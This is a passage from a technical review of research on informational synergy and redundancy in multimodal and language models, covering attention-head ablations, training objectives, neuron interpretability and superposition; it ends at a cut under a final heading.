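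The two findings are compatible. These models are transformers, in which attention copies information between positions. By the late layers, the question's positions can contain what the model has extracted from the image, so the answer can be decoded without the image's positions. The answer still depends on both original inputs. As in the circle-and-square example, synergy is high between the inputs but low between the parts of the network that hold the result.

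An intervention by Wu and colleagues supports this explanation. When they blocked attention from the image to the question, more information remained unique to the image positions, and synergy between the image and question positions rose. The higher synergy indicated that the model had failed to bring the information together in one place.

The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups used different questions and estimators. Wu and colleagues compressed the activations and then applied Gaussian formulas, which can miss relations like XOR. Each of their sources also summarises thousands of units, so the result doesn't show whether units within the question's positions hold the answer jointly.

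### Synergy heads and hallucination

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, investigated which attention heads matter when a model hallucinates, for example by describing an object that is not in the picture. Attention heads are the parallel units in a transformer layer that move information between positions in the input.

For each head, they compared its normal output with its output when noise replaced the image, the text or both. Let D be the resulting change, based on the angle between the two outputs. The scores are

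image score = D(both masked) − D(text masked)

language score = D(both masked) − D(image masked)

synergy score = D(image masked) + D(text masked) − D(both masked)

As Qin and colleagues state, the last score is not PID synergy. It measures changes in direction rather than information in bits. Even if those changes matched the corresponding mutual informations, the score would equal the net synergy, S − R, which could be negative.

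The name *synergy head* is also misleading because Qin and colleagues don't use the synergy score to choose these heads. They set aside heads with little influence and heads dominated by either the image or the language score, and call all the rest synergy heads. A head that just added an image signal to a text signal could qualify, so "mixed heads" would be a more accurate name.

In these heads, the image and language scores made up 0.43 and 0.54 of the total when the model produced correct words. For hallucinated words, their shares were 0.28 and 0.62. The shift towards language appeared with every masking method the researchers tried. The number and strength of the heads dominated by one modality were not strongly related to hallucination.

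Qin and colleagues then rescaled the image and text content that passed through the mixed heads, to bring the image's share closer to a chosen target. The proportion of captions with at least one invented object fell from 51.0 to 36.9 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 27.2 to 23.3 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Shifting the balance towards language slightly lowered scores on a general benchmark, from 72.5 to 72.1 for LLaVA and from 76.8 to 75.6 for Qwen. Weighting the image too heavily also made the answers worse.

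This is good evidence that the balance between image and text in these heads affects hallucination, but the researchers scored each head separately, so it isn't evidence about information that several heads carry only in combination.

### Training a model to need both modalities

Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026), in *SynIB*, changed the training objective to encourage synergy directly. SynIB, short for Synergistic Information Bottleneck, runs the model once on the complete input and again with part of one modality replaced by noise. Its loss is

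L = E[ −log q(y|x₁,x₂) ] + λ E[ KL( q(·|x̃₁,x₂) ‖ r ) ]

where q is the model's prediction, x̃₁ is the corrupted first modality and r is a fixed reference distribution that represents an uncertain answer. KL measures how far the prediction is from r, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the usual reward for correct answers. The second penalises the model for staying confident when it lacks part of one modality, and a matching term does the same for the other modality.

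SynIB trains the model to become unsure when part of a modality is missing, which favours answers that depend on both modalities. This is nearly the opposite of dropout, which favours redundant copies of information.

The noise can replace features at random or follow a learned mask. The learned mask keeps the features that allow a prediction from one modality and corrupts the rest. If the model is still confident, it must be relying on one modality alone.

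Kontras and colleagues tested SynIB on five real-world benchmarks. To find examples that might need both modalities, they selected those that every single-modality model got wrong. The table compares SynIB, using the learned mask, with the best competing method on three benchmarks. Gains are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Examples that single-modality models got wrong | Gain on those examples | Gain on all examples |
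|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 26.5% | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| MUStARD (sarcasm) | 12.7% | +7.8 | +3.8 |
| UR-Funny (humour) | 11.6% | +3.6 | −0.9 |

On MOSI, a sentiment benchmark, only 17 examples met the criterion, too few for a firm conclusion. For the fifth benchmark, the researchers made "ironic" clips by replacing an actor's voice with one expressing a conflicting emotion. SynIB detected these better than the strongest competing method at every proportion of ironic clips they tried.

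The gains are modest, and some of the selected examples may simply be difficult or mislabelled. Kontras and colleagues also note that their loss is a practical substitute for synergy and does not compute a PID of the trained model. Better accuracy on these examples suggests that the model uses the modalities together more, but the researchers did not measure synergy.

A controlled experiment shows more clearly why ordinary training falls short. Kontras and colleagues built a dataset in which 10 per cent of the examples required an XOR of the two modalities and the rest could be solved from one alone. A normally trained model learned the XOR examples in its training set but scored 50 per cent on new ones, no better than chance. A model trained with SynIB and the learned mask scored 89 per cent on new XOR examples.

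The XOR examples produced a stronger learning signal than any other kind of example, and the other examples did not interfere with them. The model memorised the few XOR examples without learning the rule. Its architecture could combine the modalities, since the same model did so under SynIB.

The usual loss is low for a correct answer however the model reaches it. If the model can solve most examples from one modality and memorise the rest, the loss does little to make it learn to combine images and text. Standard training can still produce synergy between them when enough examples require it, as the instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5 suggests.

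Fang and colleagues reweighted the training examples instead of changing the loss. They tripled the weight of examples where a model seemed likely to benefit from combining image and text but did not yet do so, and halved the weight of those it answered mainly from the text. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised synergy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 1.20 to 1.36 bits and its score on MMStar, a visual reasoning benchmark, from 62.0 to 64.3. In Gemma3-12B, which started with little synergy, synergy barely changed and the score fell from 56.2 to 54.3.

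### Consequences for the small-network finding

Proca and colleagues found more synergy among hidden units in small recurrent networks that had learned tasks in two modalities. The studies of large models neither confirm nor refute this finding, because none tests it directly. They measure synergy between whole modalities, large sets of positions or single heads, and do not compare synergy among hidden units after training on one modality and after training on two.

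A network trained on several modalities does not always integrate them. Models that received both video and sound relied mostly on video, and models trained in the ordinary way failed to learn a rare XOR between modalities. Synergy between inputs seems to depend on how often the training examples require the network to combine them, and on whether memorising the examples is easier.

A model may integrate images and text successfully without leaving synergy among the units that hold the result. In the LLaVA models, image information moved into the question's positions, and synergy between the image and question positions almost disappeared. If units behave in the same way, a large model could combine images and text well and still have less synergy in its late layers than a model that combines them poorly.

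## Synergy among attention heads in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) measured synergy between pairs of attention heads in a language model. They found that heads in the middle layers tend to be synergistic and that disabling them does unusual damage to the model. Riedl and Rosas use the study as their main example of synergy inside language models.

### One number for each head

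A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, every attention head produces a vector, or list of numbers, that feeds into the model's running representation of the text. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reduced each vector to its length, or L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). They recorded this length over 100 generated tokens, giving one time series per head.

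The 60 prompts covered six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to describing a city floating in the sky. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In another model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, the units analyzed were experts, parallel subnetworks from which the model selects a few for each token.

The length of a head's output vector shows how strongly the head responds, but not what it contributes. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, but they point in different directions and could favour different words. Two heads could jointly encode a fact in the directions of their outputs, and the lengths would not reflect it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is a simplification.

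They also left out the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention. DeepSeek's experts are a partial exception, since each is a small MLP. MLP layers contain a large share of a transformer's parameters, and many researchers think they store factual knowledge.

### Integrated information decomposition

To follow two heads through time, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used an extension of PID called integrated information decomposition, or ΦID, in which the target also has two parts. It starts from the time-delayed mutual information,

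I(X₁,ₜ, X₂,ₜ; X₁,ₜ₊₁, X₂,ₜ₊₁)

which is what the present states of two units reveal about their joint state one step later. At either moment, information can be redundant, unique to unit 1, unique to unit 2, or synergistic. Four possibilities now and four at the next step make 16 terms. If information is unique to one head now and redundant a step later, for instance, the other head has acquired a copy.

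The study uses only two of the 16 terms. *Persistent redundancy* is information that is redundant at both moments, and *persistent synergy* is information that is synergistic at both. The brain study by Luppi and colleagues used the same two terms.

As in ordinary PID, the calculation needs a redundancy function. The version of MMI for ΦID sets persistent redundancy to the smallest of the four mutual informations between one unit now and one unit later:

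Red→Red = min I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁)

where i and j can each be 1 or 2. Similar minima and Möbius inversion give the other 15 terms. Riedl and Rosas write that the study used MMI, although its own methods section gives the formula for I_min.

The table applies the MMI version to three idealised pairs of binary units. In the last row, both units change at random from step to step, but whether their values match never changes.

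| Pair of units | Total (bits) | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the same bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each keeps its own independent bit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only their agreement or disagreement persists | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first and last rows are correct, but the middle row has the same problem as the two-bit copy, in a more extreme form. Its two units are unrelated, yet the method assigns them 2 bits of persistent synergy, twice as much as it assigns the pair that does hold its information jointly. Four of the other terms are −1 bit each, which keeps the total at 2 bits.

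Continuous signals can also show synergy when they are independent. Their persistent synergy under MMI is then twice the information that the less predictable signal carries about its own next value. Two heads whose output lengths drift slowly and independently would therefore look highly synergistic, even if no part of the model combined them.

This calculation means that a high score can reflect either joint information or independent activity, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. It does not show that the heads in real models act independently. Using I_min would not necessarily help, because it also gives positive synergy for the ordinary two-bit copy. One could first check whether the high-scoring heads are simply those whose lengths change slowly and correlate weakly with the lengths of other heads.

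### Ranking the heads

A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs of heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged each head's synergy over all its pairings with other heads and did the same for redundancy. They then subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank, as Luppi and colleagues had done for brain regions. In all four model families, heads in the middle layers ranked higher for synergy than for redundancy, while heads in the early and late layers ranked higher for redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a *synergistic core*.

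The ranks show where synergy is relatively high within a model, but not how much there is. If every pair's synergy doubled, no head would change rank. As with the brain regions, a head at the synergistic end could still have more redundancy than synergy. As Riedl and Rosas point out, the result also covers only pairs of heads, not information that needs three or more.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues followed Pythia-1B, an open model whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. Early copies had no synergistic core, and one emerged gradually. Networks with random weights also lacked one, so the core comes from training and not from the transformer design alone.

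This result is good evidence that training makes layers differ in how their heads vary together. It does not show that total synergy grows, because a core can appear whether the total rises, falls or stays the same. It also does not test the claim that Proca and colleagues made about small networks, because the researchers did not compare models trained on different numbers of tasks or modalities.

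### Disabling the most synergistic heads

To find out whether the core matters, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disabled heads one after another, either starting with the most synergistic or in random order. After each step, they compared the next-token probabilities of the damaged model with those of the intact one:

D = (1/T) Σₜ Σₓ pₜ(x) log₂ ( pₜ(x) / p′ₜ(x) )

Here pₜ(x) is the probability the intact model gives to token x at step t, p′ₜ(x) is the damaged model's probability, and T is the number of tokens. If the intact model is certain of a token and the damaged model gives it a probability of one half, that step contributes 1 bit. Both models were given the text the intact model had generated, so an early mistake by the damaged model could not affect later comparisons.

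Disabling the most synergistic heads first changed the probabilities more than disabling heads at random. Such a change is not always harmful, since a damaged model might just word its answer differently, so the researchers also tested accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25 per cent of heads reduced accuracy disproportionately.

Depth could also explain these results. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the randomly selected heads come from every layer and the most redundant heads are mostly near the first and last layers. Neither comparison holds depth constant. If damage to the middle layers is especially harmful for some other reason, any score that peaks there will appear to identify important heads.

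Some earlier studies removed middle layers from language models with little loss of performance, which would make the ablation result more surprising and the depth explanation less likely. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those studies used tasks that required little integration. From this, Riedl and Rosas predict that the middle layers become indispensable when an answer depends on combining independent pieces of information. Their example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where the short distance favours walking but the car has to be there.

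A better control would rank heads within each layer and disable the same number from every layer, taking the more synergistic heads in one condition and the more redundant ones in the other. If disabling the more synergistic heads still did more damage, depth could not explain the difference.

The ranking avoids one weakness of the neuron lesions in small networks, where idle units ranked at the bottom. A head whose output never changes has no synergy and no redundancy, so it comes last on both lists, and subtracting one rank from the other places it near the middle. Idle heads therefore can't explain a difference between the most synergistic and the most redundant heads. They could still explain part of the difference from random heads, because a random selection would include some idle ones.

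### Fine-tuning half of the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the core is a good place to add new skills. They took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and updated only the more synergistic half of its heads, the more redundant half or a random half. They ran each condition five times.

They used two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training lasted 5,000 steps with eight attempts per step, on the training problems from MATH.

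With reinforcement learning, the synergistic half gave the best results. Its advantage, measured by Hedges' g, was about 1.4 over a random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a correction for small samples. With supervised fine-tuning, there was no significant difference.

Hedges' g measures the difference in accuracy relative to how much accuracy varies between runs, so a large g can reflect a small gain. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.2 percentage points, a g of 5.0 corresponds to a gain of one point. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only five runs per condition. The usual approximation gives a 95 per cent range of about 0 to 2.8 for the advantage over random heads and 2.5 to 7.5 for the advantage over redundant heads. The evidence that training the redundant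 half worked poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence for an advantage over random heads.

The researchers evaluated each reinforcement-learning run on MATH at six points and reported the best score, which adds some uncertainty because the best score may partly reflect luck. If the six scores differed only by independent random noise, the best would on average be about 1.3 standard deviations too high. This would inflate the scores in all three conditions equally if they were equally noisy, but it would favour a condition whose scores fluctuated more. Using separate problems to choose the checkpoint would avoid this bias.

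Depth could also explain this result. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that GRPO changed the internal representations of Qwen2.5-1.5B most around layer 12, in the middle of the network, and left the early and late layers comparatively stable. Training the middle heads may work better because GRPO makes most of its changes there anyway. However, the location varies between models. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that freezing the late layers during reinforcement learning eliminated the gains in vision-language models, although late layers belong to the redundant region in the language models that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues studied.

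Riedl and Rosas infer from the contrast between the two kinds of training that models need reinforcement learning to use synergistic representations. The evidence for this is thin, because a non-significant difference in a few runs does not rule out a real one. The contrast is also hard to explain from what is known about the training signal. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) reports that the most active 30 per cent of layers carried only 35.7 per cent of the gradient under GRPO, while earlier work put their share at more than 80 per cent in supervised fine-tuning. On those figures, the choice of layers should matter more for supervised fine-tuning than for GRPO. One possible reason it did not is that the supervised signal is concentrated in MLP layers, so the choice of heads makes little difference.

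It is also unclear what the models learned. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), GRPO training on school mathematics problems raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 13 percentage points under strict scoring, but by only 3 points under lenient scoring, which is more forgiving about how an answer is presented. Most of the improvement on these new problems was therefore in the format of the answers. Scoring the three conditions both ways would show whether training the synergistic heads improves the models' mathematics or the format of their answers.

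### A near replication

*Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the closest thing to an independent replication. It uses the same output lengths and the same two ΦID terms, with MMI and a Gaussian estimator, so it tests whether the pattern recurs but not whether the pattern depends on the measure.

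They recorded models answering ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each head, they subtracted average persistent redundancy from average persistent synergy. Unlike a difference in ranks, this score preserves magnitudes, so it could show whether synergy grows during training. However, they applied it only to models that had finished training.

The pattern was clearest in Qwen3-8B, where synergy was highest from about layer 11 to layer 23. Synergy peaked somewhat earlier in Qwen3-4B and covered a broader range of layers in Qwen3-14B. Gemma 3 had a noisier profile, and in Llama 3.1, both kinds of heads alternated through the intermediate layers. It seems common for synergy to be concentrated away from the outermost layers, but not for it to form a single, well-defined core.

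Zhang and colleagues also partly accounted for the missing MLP layers by measuring the length of each layer's whole MLP update. In Qwen3-4B, these updates alone showed a gradual change with depth, and adding the attention output made the middle region more distinct. However, this method gives only one number for an entire MLP layer, so it cannot show how the layer's thousands of neurons share information.

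Accuracy on GSM8K consistently fell faster when the researchers disabled the more synergistic heads first than when they disabled the more redundant ones first. It also typically fell faster than when they disabled heads at random. The Llama result is the most useful for judging the depth explanation, because the two kinds of heads were more mixed across layers in that model. It weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, since the researchers did not match the heads layer by layer.

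They left the first and last layers out of this test to focus on internal computation. That choice may also have widened the gap, because it excluded some heads that handle input and output from the redundant group, and removing those heads could have been very damaging.

In a separate experiment that did not use information decomposition, the researchers made sequences that follow the same rule with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a simple linear classifier to recognise the rule in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. The classifier worked best on the updates from the internal layers. Those layers therefore carry information about abstract patterns, which is another reason damaging them could hurt reasoning. But the classifier used each layer's whole update, so its success does not show whether the heads encode the rule jointly.

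In a map of how attention heads relate to one another, synergistic and redundant heads were mixed together on ARC-Easy, the easier of two sets of science questions, but formed two separate clusters on the harder set, ARC-Challenge. Zhang and colleagues describe this change as a phase transition. However, heads can separate more sharply without an increase in overall synergy, and the harder questions do not necessarily have more sources of information to combine.

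### Other measures of attention heads

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) appears to contradict the idea of synergy between heads. The study recorded the text positions each head attended to most in 500 GSM8K examples, then calculated a score for groups of three heads. The score amounts to O-information with the sign reversed, and it was negative for every group, which means that redundancy dominated.

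Part of the disagreement is only apparent. For BERT and GPT-2, the analysis covered the first layer, where Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found redundancy.

A more basic problem is that the measured redundancy probably reflects the small number of examples. In BERT, the mutual information between almost every pair of heads was about 6.215 nats, the natural logarithm of 500, which is the highest value that 500 examples can produce. This value arises when each head's attention pattern is different for every example. Any head's pattern is then enough to identify the example, so the heads appear completely redundant. GPT-2 came close to the same limit. The study is therefore not good evidence against synergy.

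Bouchaffra also calculated an importance score for each head in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The score adds a head's entropy to half of the information it shares with each other head in its layer. It has no term for synergy, yet the most important heads were again in the middle, in layers 8 to 16 of 22. In GPT-2, removing the 20 per cent of heads with the lowest scores raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while random removal raised it to about 38. A score that increases with shared information can therefore also be highest in the middle layers and work better than random selection, so neither result is specific to synergy.

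A more direct approach is to disable heads in combination and see how well the model still answers. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, using ten GPT-2 heads from a circuit that earlier researchers identified. The circuit helps the model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

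For each pair of heads i and j, they calculated

Δ(C) = L(C with i) + L(C with j) − L(C with both) − L(C)

where C is a set of other heads that remain active and L is the model's loss. A positive value means that restoring both heads helps more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means that they partly replace each other. The researchers define a pair's synergy as the largest positive value over all choices of C, and its redundancy as the largest negative one. A pair can therefore have both.

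The method distinguished backup heads, which can substitute for others, from pairs of heads that work together. Some heads had little effect alone but were synergistic in a pair, so disabling one head at a time would not have revealed them. Qin and colleagues, by contrast, scored each of their "synergy heads" separately.

This measure is better suited to testing claims about joint computation because it uses each head's full output, not only its length, and its target is the correct answer rather than the heads' own next state. It also partly avoids the two-bit copy problem, since two heads that contribute separately and additively to the loss have a Δ of zero. However, it measures synergy as a difference in loss, which can't be compared with PID synergy in bits. Noise can also produce apparent synergy because the measure takes the largest value over many sets, so Aghilar and colleagues apply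 a detection threshold.

The main obstacle is the number of possible combinations of heads. Ten heads have 1,024 combinations, all of which the researchers could test. Thirty heads have more than a billion, so for a whole language model they would have to sample combinations or choose in advance which heads to examine.

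## What the results imply about where capability is stored

A trained network could store a capability in combinations of units, in single units or in many copies. These arrangements would respond differently to pruning, editing, inspection and damage, so experiments on large models can help tell them apart even where nobody can calculate synergy.

### Three pictures of storage

Suppose a later layer needs one bit, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. In the combination picture, the bit is the parity of five units. In the single-unit picture, one unit carries it. In the copy picture, five units each carry it, and the later layer can read it from any one of them. If damage removes units at random, the probability that the bit survives follows the same formulas as under dropout. The table shows the share of its bits that a network would keep if it stored many of them in the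 same way.

| Units removed | Combinations of five | Single units | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 10% | 41% |

As units are removed, a network that relies on combinations of units loses most of its skills early, while one that relies on copies seems unharmed until most of its units are gone. Any one skill disappears all at once if it depends on a single unit or a combination. With copies, it can fade gradually, because a later layer that adds up five copies loses only a fifth of the signal with each copy removed. A sudden loss is therefore evidence against copies, but it is consistent with the skill depending on either a single unit or a combination.

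Engineers prune a network by permanently removing units to make it smaller. They can remove the most units when the network stores copies of a skill. If five units each hold a copy, four can go. But an engineer who disables units one at a time, then removes every unit that made no difference, will delete all five, because each looks dispensable while the others are present. When a skill depends on a combination of units, little can be removed. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) proposes compressing models by preserving their most synergistic components, which assumes that important skills depend on combinations.

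If one unit holds a fact and nothing else, someone editing the network can change that unit without side effects. If a combination of units holds the fact, changing any one of them changes the answer but also disturbs every other fact that depends on that unit. If several units each hold a copy of the fact, the editor has to find every copy, because any that remain can still supply the old answer.

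**Inspection.** Whether a search of one unit at a time finds a skill depends on whether the researcher reads the units or disables them.

| Storage | Reading one unit | Disabling one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Combination | Reveals nothing | Removes the skill |
| Single unit | Reveals the skill | Removes the skill |
| Copies | Reveals the skill | Has no effect |

Some codes can't be found by reading or disabling units one at a time. Let s be a fact with three possible values, 0, 1 and 2, and let r be a random number from the same range. Suppose three units carry r, r + s and r + 2s, each taken modulo 3. Any two of them reveal s, so disabling one does no harm, but reading only one reveals nothing about s. Real networks may mix all these arrangements.

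### The case for a shift towards synergy

Riedl and Rosas favour the view that the most capable systems store capability in combinations of parts. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. AI researchers more often call an ability emergent when it appears only in larger models, but its sudden appearance can be an artefact of how a test is scored. Riedl and Rosas's criterion compares a whole system with its parts, so it applies to systems of any size.

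The criterion is a definition, so experiments can show whether it is useful but not whether it is true. Whether a system meets it also depends on the redundancy function. Under MMI, two neurons that carry unrelated bits meet the criterion whenever the outcome includes both bits. In their reporting guidelines, Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to try their method on a case that separates MMI from BROJA, and to add a second measure from a different family. Yet in one of their main examples, an experiment in which groups of language-model agents guess numbers that must add up to a hidden target, they used MMI and I_min, which make the same mistake on the two-bit copy, where the outcome consists of two unrelated bits.

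The paper's introduction suggests more broadly that limited resources push increasingly capable systems from robust redundancy to efficient synergy, but none of the tests proposed for the paper's five numbered conjectures addresses this. The table separates the paper's claims that bear on where capability is stored.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Heads in the middle layers rank higher for synergy, and disabling them does unusual damage | Finding, limited to pairs of heads |
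| Dropout makes networks more redundant | Finding in small networks |
| Synergy grows as a network learns more diverse tasks or modalities | Finding in small networks that may depend on the redundancy function |
| Greater width lowers synergy and greater depth raises it | Assertion with no source cited |
| Models tend to fail where the answer depends on several factors jointly | Conjecture with a proposed test |
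| Reasoning models have less synergy in each pass through the network | Conjecture with a proposed test |
| Limited resources push capable systems towards synergy | Suggestion with no proposed test |

The last two claims are in tension. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Riedl and Rosas conjecture that writing these steps moves the combining of information from the network into the text, where the model can look up one partial result at a time. If so, a more capable model could have less synergy among its units. Both claims can hold only if the text the model has written counts as part of the system.

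They also list, as an observable sign of synergy, the failure of "modular interpretability", the attempt to understand a model part by part. Recent work on single neurons is directly relevant to that prediction.

### Readable neurons in language models

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can understand most neurons in modern language models. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation, so a neuron with two clean poles can have two jobs. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even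 by its most generous measure.

The 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak activations the auditor counts and what they treat as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", later detected "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An auditor who saw only the final neuron might report that it does two unrelated jobs.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token to a few of its many experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Most neurons had a single or dominant role,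 though some had several.

The experiment shows that information does not depend heavily on combinations of weakly active neurons. It does not show that the model contains spare copies, because a neuron that is weak on one token may be essential on the next. Information could also still depend on many combinations of the strongest neurons, since the researchers kept 320 in each layer, which form 51,040 pairs.

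Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar view by examining what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, although the inputs look unrelated.

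Other researchers still find mixed neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept consistently respond to others, but that different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation. If an activation between 1 and 2 indicates one concept and an activation between 3 and 4 indicates another, the neuron's value is enough to tell them apart without information from other neurons.

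These findings count against the idea that neuron-by-neuron study must fail, but they do not establish the single-unit picture. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If one neuron held the fact, or if the fact depended on an exact combination of neurons, changing one neuron would often be enough. The result fits better with several neurons holding copies of the fact, or with each making a partial contribution and the total exceeding what the model needs.

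The results for grammar are more mixed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the model's preference for the right verb form, kept the highest-scoring ones and replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons with their averages. Keeping about 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons preserved almost all of the preference. When they instead replaced only those 200, the preference almost vanished.

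The second test shows that few working copies existed outside the group. Neither test shows how the information is distributed among the 200 neurons. They could each add a little evidence, duplicate one another or work only in combination.

Attempts to make models forget test the editing predictions less directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This could happen because copies of the knowledge survived, or because the training added a mechanism that blocks the answer and leaves a single store intact.

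### How a neuron with one meaning takes part in synergy

Synergy is the information that several neurons together provide about a particular target. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning, in that we know what activates it or what it contributes, and still provide no information about the target by itself.

Suppose one neuron is active when a sentence in a film review contains "not", and another when its adjective is favourable. The target is the reviewer's verdict, which is positive for "good" and "not bad" and negative for "bad" and "not good". If all four are equally common, neither neuron alone predicts the verdict, but the two together determine it. This is XOR, which has one bit of synergy under both MMI and BROJA, even though an auditor would give each neuron a clear label. If a neuron in a later layer computes the verdict, an auditor could label that neuron too, and it would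 predict the verdict on its own.

Specialised neurons may be necessary for synergy. Riedl and Rosas state as a principle that a system's parts must differ to complement one another, since identical parts carry only redundant information. A model whose neurons have distinct functions meets that condition. This is in tension with their expectation that studying a model part by part will fail, because a researcher could understand every part correctly and then study how the parts combine.

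Arora and colleagues found this kind of structure in how a model answers a two-step question, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as the link from city to state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. The state alone does not determine the answer, because a different question about the same state can have a different answer. The model therefore has to use both the neurons for the state and those for the request, even though each set has a plain meaning by itself.

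Ambiguous neurons also have to be interpreted together with other neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that, in general, interactions with other components distinguish a neuron's different roles. They describe one neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A later layer could use other active neurons to determine which of the two applies.

It is less clear how much of a model's activity depends on such interactions. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, studied the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. He then tried to predict what the autoencoder had missed, using both weighted sums of its features and products of feature pairs. Together these cut the error by 23.4 per cent, but the products accounted for only 4.5 per cent of that reduction,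 or about 1 per cent of the original error.

This suggests that pairwise interactions play a small part in that layer. But the products covered only pairs of features that the autoencoder had already found, and the target was the layer's own activations, so an interaction that barely affects those activations could still determine an answer. The result also doesn't measure the amount of synergy, since weighted sums can be synergistic too.

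### Synergy and superposition

Superposition is a different idea, although people often use it to explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activation across them. These patterns overlap, but they interfere little when few features are active at once. Superposition is also distinct from polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains.

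A small example shows superposition without synergy. Let two neurons store three features, of which exactly one is active at a time.

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If the three features are equally common, identifying the active one takes log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Neuron 2 has a different value for each feature, so it provides all 1.585 bits by itself and there is no synergy. If A and B can be active together, their patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87. Neuron 2 then has the same value as for B alone, so telling the two cases apart also requires neuron 1. Superposition can therefore create dependence on several neurons, but the amount varies with which features occur together.

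The film review example is the reverse case. It has two features and one neuron for each, so there is no superposition, yet the verdict depends entirely on the combination of the two features. Synergy can therefore be high even when each neuron represents a single feature, and a rise in synergy is not evidence that a network has run out of neurons.

Cammarata disputes that superposition explained the mixed neurons. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had almost no neurons that researchers could easily interpret. After Cammarata changed the architecture but not the size or the training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, it should have persisted, because the network had no more neurons than before. This is a strong argument about one kind of image network, but it does not show that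 language models never use superposition.

### Whether scarcity of neurons drives synergy

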